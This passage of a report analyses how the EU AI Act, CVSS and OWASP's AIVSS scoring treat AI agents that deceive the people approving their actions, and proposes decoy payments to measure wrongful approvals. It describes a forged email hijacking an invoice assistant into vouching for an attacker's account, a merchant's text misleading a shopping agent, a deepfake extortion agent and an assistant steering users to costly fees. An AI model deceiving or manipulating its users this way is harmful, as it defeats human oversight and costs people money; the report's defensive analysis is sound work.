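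Phoning about all 200 payments at ten minutes each would take 33 hours a week. Phoning about only the three changed accounts would take half an hour, plus any delay when nobody answers. No experiment seems to have measured how much such calls reduce deception by agents. The case for them is that the supplier is independent of the agent and that the employee doesn't have to notice anything. The calls don't help with the express-transfer fee, because the supplier doesn't know what the payment company charges.

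### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
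4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It would probably not cover the payment company, because a small fee on each transfer is hardly significant harm, even if the fees add up to a large sum across all its customers. The invoice fraud does serious harm, but the attacker is already committing a crime, so the ban is unlikely to deter them. An agent that misleads people in pursuit of its own task is harder to classify, because the words "or the effect" suggest that nobody has to intend the result, while "purposefully" suggests that somebody does. The European Commission has published guidelines, but as the Bundesnetzagentur points out, they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

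The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely.

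These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

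Article 14 of the European Commission's *AI Act*, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, would probably not cover an assistant that pays invoices. The Act's high-risk uses include sorting CVs and scoring loan applicants, but not paying suppliers. An agent that recommends a job candidate, like the one in HAT-Lab, would therefore need human oversight by law, while a company could choose how much oversight to give its invoice assistant.

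Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may be as weak a remedy as self-reported checking habits were in HAT-Lab. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider could warn about over-reliance in its manual, and a deployer could still give one employee sixty requests to approve in one morning. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover human oversight requirements. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but would need something like decoy requests to find out whether anyone would press it.

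The Act comes closest to requiring an independent check in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The rule would protect against a careless reviewer, but it would be less effective against a deceptive system if both reviewers relied on the same screen.

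## How risk scores treat the human factor and transparency

A security team usually knows of more flaws than it can fix this month, and a severity score helps it decide where to start. The usual one is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, classes scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, not the probability that someone will attack a particular company. The *cvss v40 user guide* (2023) from FIRST, the organisation that owns CVSS, explains that the base score reflects worst-case assumptions about threats and surroundings until a user adjusts it.

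AIVSS is OWASP's extension of CVSS for AI agents. Version 0.8, which seems to be the latest, dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores, along with its own judgment, to class each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release. The class determines how deeply the company tests the agent, so if the score doesn't cover manipulation, the company may never test for it.

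### How AIVSS builds a score

The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS score and then rates the agent on ten factors, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, tools, natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, dealings with other agents, and self-modification. Their sum, *F*, feeds into the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × threat multiplier

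AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The AARS fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

The factors add a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so they matter most when the CVSS score is low. With a multiplier of 0.97, a full mark on one factor adds 0.77 to a flaw rated 2.1 but only 0.06 to a flaw rated 9.4. The mitigation factor has a much larger effect because it multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which reduces even a 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it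 once companies report how well their defences work.

The choice of formula matters a great deal. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by shopping agents, used AIVSS version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum. In one of its threats, text from a merchant misleads a shopping agent before the user signs off on a purchase. With a CVSS score of 8.3, a factor sum of 6.5 and a multiplier of 0.97, the threat scored 7.2, which is high. The version 0.8 formula turns the same numbers into 9.4, which is critical. (One factor has changed since version 0.5, so this assumes that natural language would get the mark that planning got.)

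OWASP advises treating scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, and acting only on differences that cross from one band into another.

### The inputs that bear on manipulation

CVSS has a metric for whether an attack needs a person's help. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines its three values. "None" means the attack works without any user other than the attacker, "passive" means a user takes part in a limited, involuntary way, and "active" means a user consciously does something specific or undermines a protection. The score is highest for "none".

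Three of the AIVSS factors also matter here.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | The agent acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Natural language | Structured commands only | Language serves for search and questions, not actions | Language directly drives tools and plans |
| Opacity | Full traceability | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |

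The natural-language factor covers the language that goes into an agent and controls it, but not the output through which the agent could manipulate people. An assistant that only answers questions scores 0.5, however persuasive its answers are. The rubric defines opacity by what an investigator could reconstruct afterwards, so the accounts assistant could keep a perfect log and score 0 for opacity even if it gave the employee a false assurance.

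### A deepfake that extorts a chief executive

OWASP works through a case in which an attacker uses leaked data to build a convincing fake identity, then has an agent use it to extort a chief executive. The CVSS score is 7.4, and would be higher if the attack didn't need the executive to engage with the fake. The agent gets a full mark on seven factors, including autonomy, natural language and opacity, and half a mark for interacting with other agents, for a total *F* of 7.5. The AARS is 2.6 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 1.89, which brings the final score to 9.3.

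| Change to the case | *F* | Mitigation factor | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1.00 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Opacity set to 0 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 9.0 | Critical |
| Opacity and autonomy set to 0 | 5.5 | 1.00 | 8.8 | High |
| Strong mitigation only | 7.5 | 0.67 | 6.2 | Medium |

Making this agent fully transparent does not change its band under OWASP's rule. Putting a person in charge of its actions as well is just enough to move the case into the high band. Strong mitigation lowers the score to 6.2, below the CVSS score of 7.4 that OWASP describes as the floor.

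The agent in this case belongs to the attacker, so setting autonomy to zero would mean that the attacker approves each of the agent's moves, which wouldn't help the executive. OWASP gives opacity a full mark because the deception "is designed to be undetectable", but its rubric for opacity is about logs, and the attacker could log everything without the executive learning of the deception.

OWASP gives opacity the maximum score in all ten of its worked cases, for reasons ranging from missing logs to a malicious software library that looks like the real one. Because the score is always the same, it can't help rank the flaws. It also doesn't show whether the auditor, the monitoring team or the victim lacked information.

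### How an approval button lowers the score

Suppose the accounts department is choosing between an assistant that pays invoices by itself and one that needs the employee to confirm each payment. In both versions, a forged email can make the assistant present the attacker's account as genuine. Requiring confirmation lowers the CVSS score, because the attack now depends on a user's action, and lowers the autonomy factor from 1 to 0. The CVSS scores and factor sums below are invented, but the direction of each change follows from the scoring rules.

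| Version | CVSS | *F* | Mitigation factor | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant pays alone | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 8.7 |
| Employee confirms | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 7.6 |
| Employee confirms, and the assessor counts this as strong mitigation | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.67 | 5.1 |

The formula allows an assessor to count the same button three times, which lowers the assistant's risk rating from high to medium. But the fraud targets the person who presses the button. HAT-Lab participants who had seen only a disclaimer missed 91.4 per cent of attacks. If the employee is like them, her confirmation would stop roughly 9 attacks in 100. The formula lowers the score by the same amount regardless of how many attacks her confirmation stops.

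AIVSS is right to lower a score when a company adds a human approval step. It rates technical flaws, and a flaw is harder to exploit if the attacker needs someone's help. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, notes that some threats work only when a user takes a particular action, while others work at any time. Human approval also stops attacks that don't depend on deceiving anyone. If a hijacked assistant had to ask before forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger, many employees would refuse. But AIVSS is wrong to ignore how well the approvers can resist the attack when it sets the size of the reduction.

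OWASP's mitigation rule partly addresses this by counting a defence as strong only if someone has validated it and it holds up under real operating conditions. An approval step that nobody has tested against realistic attacks is partial at best, which would raise the assistant's score from 5.1 to 6.3. OWASP sets no such condition for the autonomy factor, where having a person in the loop scores zero whether or not that person reads the requests.

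OWASP's advice on remedies has a similar gap. When most of a score comes from the agent's capabilities, OWASP recommends constraining the agent, for example through more human oversight. Its main example is an online assistant whose goal an attacker gradually shifts until it gives inaccurate answers without setting off any monitoring. The example scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. More oversight would help if the overseer could check the answers independently, but an overseer who only read them could also be misled.

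The scoring of that example also counts the attacker as a user. OWASP rates user interaction as active because the attacker has to chat with the assistant, but CERT/CC's definition covers only users other than the attacker. OWASP then halves the autonomy mark because the manipulation needs continuing human interaction, which also comes from the attacker. The attacker's effort therefore lowers the score twice, while the people who rely on the wrong answers don't affect it.

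Even careful assessors could disagree about an approval. The employee confirms the payment consciously, which suggests "active", but she does not know that she is helping an attacker, which suggests "passive". *Beyond the Mandate* uses "passive" for the misled shopping agent. In its demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50, and the merchant claims in its text that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The user reads this explanation, sees no warning and approves the higher limit.

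### Where human manipulation fits among OWASP's risks

OWASP organises AIVSS around ten core risks, such as tool misuse and cascading failures, none of which is named for the manipulation of people. In an appendix, OWASP matches these risks with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. ASI09, the entry on exploiting people's trust in agents, falls mainly under Agent Identity Impersonation, with secondary matches to Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation and Agent Access Control Violation. OWASP says the matching isn't meant to be strictly one-to-one.

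The impersonation category fits the deepfake but not the invoice fraud, where the assistant speaks as itself and the employee knows who is talking to her. OWASP lists changeable identity, opacity and natural language as the factors that matter most for impersonation. An accounts assistant with a fixed identity and complete logs would score zero on the first two. Goal manipulation is a closer match because the forged email redirects the assistant, but this category describes only what happened to the assistant and omits whether the employee believed it.

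AIVSS has no obvious way to score the payment company's assistant that steers users towards express transfers. The assistant works as designed, so CVSS has no flaw to rate. CVSS also measures damage as loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) points out that AI systems also cause indirect harm, such as errors in decisions, which these categories don't capture well. *Beyond the Mandate* has a workable answer for payments, which is to count any gap between what a user meant and what the user signed as a loss of integrity. That works when someone can compare an $80 limit with a request for $50, but advice seldom comes with such a clear record of what the user wanted.

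The agent has full autonomy in nine of OWASP's ten worked cases and half autonomy in the tenth. OWASP therefore gives no example of how to score an approval step that an agent has defeated, which is the situation ASI09 describes.

### Other scores with a human or transparency component

Other schemes give the same credit for human approval. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates autonomy from 1 to 5, giving 1 to agents that need explicit approval for every action, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also puts such agents in its lowest autonomy category. *Recursive Governance* separately scores impact from 1 to 10. An agent gets an impact score of 5 if a person with real authority acts on its recommendations, and 10 if it can write directly to a trading system without confirmation. An agent that deceives the person it advises could cause the same disastrous trade as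 an agent with direct access, but have half the impact score.

Risk scores usually include transparency as a small part of a broader factor. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which presents the security vendor's own scheme, groups the transparency of an agent's reasoning with resistance to goal manipulation and checks on alignment, and the whole factor makes up 8 per cent of the attack-surface score. *CORTEX* (2025) combines gaps in explainability or traceability with bias, drift and security problems in one modifier, which is about 0.50 for a narrow weakness and 0.80 for one that spans several areas. *LLM in the Middle* notes that OWASP's general risk rating method, which predates AIVSS, ignores user interaction but counts loss of accountability, meaning how hard it is to trace an attack back to individuals. All of these measures concern what experts can find out about a system, which may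 be quite different from what its users understand.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), one of two schemes that deal with manipulation directly, scores how long manipulative effects are likely to last and how far they might spread. Twelve experts set the weights by rating 50 scenarios in three rounds. Their agreement was 0.74 on Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). That is respectable, but it doesn't show that messages with higher scores change more minds. The scores of the detection methods that Shen and colleagues tested didn't track how many minds the messages changed.

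*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) offers a checklist instead of a score. An organisation should define where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins, assess whether users find the system coercive or misleading, and review complaints about manipulation. Reviewing complaints is a good way to detect pressure, because people notice when something nags or threatens them, but it will miss much deception because people don't complain about lies they still believe.

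None of these schemes seems to have been checked against the decisions people make. The best test of AIVSS measures agreement among assessors. *Beyond the Mandate* had eight people from universities and industry each rate 15 of 25 threats by its rubric, to test whether their ratings would lead to the same severity bands as the original ones. Such a test can show whether the scores depend on who assigns them, but not whether they are correct, because assessors who all give a human approver the same credit may all be wrong.

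Raw agreement can also look better than it is. If two people each label 90 per cent of cases "safe" at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. *Beyond the Mandate* planned to use a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, which isn't standard practice. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no such statistic.

OWASP also surveyed its own contributors in December 2025 about which risks were most severe. They ranked access control first and impersonation in the middle. The survey shows what worries security experts, which may have little to do with which attacks deceive staff in an accounts department.

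### Measuring what people decide

A company could measure the human factor directly, but most measures proposed for agents leave out people's decisions. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, proposes an Unsafe Action Rate and a Time-to-Contain, among others, which a company can calculate from records of what the agent did. In those records, a fraudulent payment that an employee approved may look like a properly authorised one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor has to step in. A low rate could mean that the agent is safe or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

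| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of deceptions that a person flags | Some people flag everything, and others notice but approve anyway |
| Wrongful approval rate | Share of harmful requests that a person approves | Someone who refuses everything gets a perfect zero |
| Reliance | Share of correct advice followed, and share of incorrect advice followed | It needs advice whose correctness somebody can establish |
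| Time to notice | Delay between the deception and the first report | People who never notice have no time to record |

The wrongful approval rate is the best candidate for a sub-metric. It measures the decision that causes the harm, and the payment software already records that decision, so nobody has to interpret a questionnaire. It needs to be reported alongside the share of legitimate requests that the person refuses, because otherwise an employee who blocked every payment would get a perfect score.

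To measure both, the company could add the decoy payments suggested earlier to the employee's normal work and have the payment software block them before any money moves. Half of the decoys should carry a plain description, and half the kind of reassurance a hijacked assistant would write. If she approves 20 per cent of the plain decoys and 60 per cent of the reassuring ones, the reassurance raises her approval rate by about 40 percentage points. A test that used only plain decoys would measure her attention to account numbers but not the effect of manipulation.

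The company would need a fair number of decoys, because if its staff approve none of 20, it can be about 95 per cent confident only that the true approval rate is below 14 per cent. If they approve none of 60, that limit falls to 5 per cent. Ten reviewers who each saw two decoys a week would reach 60 in three weeks, although the result would describe the group and could hide one very trusting member. Decoys also have to stay rare, because people who expect one every morning will check more carefully than usual. The result applies only to the tricks that the testers thought of.

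The measured rate could replace guesswork in AIVSS. An assessor might accept human approval as strong mitigation only if the rate were below an agreed limit, though nobody has established what that limit should be. A more modest option is to print the rate beside the score. CVSS already has supplemental metrics, which FIRST describes as extra information that doesn't change the result. It would help if companies first agreed on one definition of the rate, since Baek and colleagues found that differing measures already make studies of agent security hard to compare.

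Detection rates are better suited to research, because they help explain why someone approved a bad request. Time to notice is useful when a company can still reverse the damage, but a simple average is misleading because it leaves out people who never notice. If one of ten deceived employees notices after two minutes and the other nine never do, the average is two minutes. The share who notice while the payment can still be reversed is a better measure.

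### Testing transparency by its effect on decisions

Measuring reliance shows why a company can't judge an explanation by how clear it seems. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and the company adds a fluent explanation to each.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
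| All recommendations accepted | 74 | 90 |
| Right decisions | 74 | 74 |

The employee now trusts the assistant more, and she would probably say in a survey that the explanations help. Yet she makes as many right decisions as before, because she accepts eight more good recommendations and eight more bad ones. If a wrong payment costs more than a delayed one, the company is worse off. An attacker who controls the assistant would benefit from the explanations, since OWASP includes fake explainability in its definition of ASI09.

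In HAT-Lab, some participants likewise trusted the agent more because it displayed a security warning. But some kinds of transparency do change decisions. Labeling Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot as AI made no real difference to its influence, while showing people its instructions roughly halved that influence. A score with a single mark for disclosure could treat the label and the instructions as equal.

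The decoy payments can also test whether an explanation helps. The company would show it with a random half of the requests, both genuine and false, and compare both error rates with and without it. The explanation helps if wrongful approvals fall without a large rise in wrongful refusals. The company could also compare a rationale written by the assistant with a notice from the payment software that the company has never paid this account before. The notice seems likely to do better because it gives the employee a fact that the attacker didn't supply.

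Logs need a separate test because they are for investigators, not for the person who approves the agent's actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) groups explainability and verifiability as one dimension of trustworthiness, but an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. To test the accounts assistant's log, the company could stage a harmless version of the fraud, give the records to an auditor who doesn't know what happened, and see whether the auditor can find the forged email.
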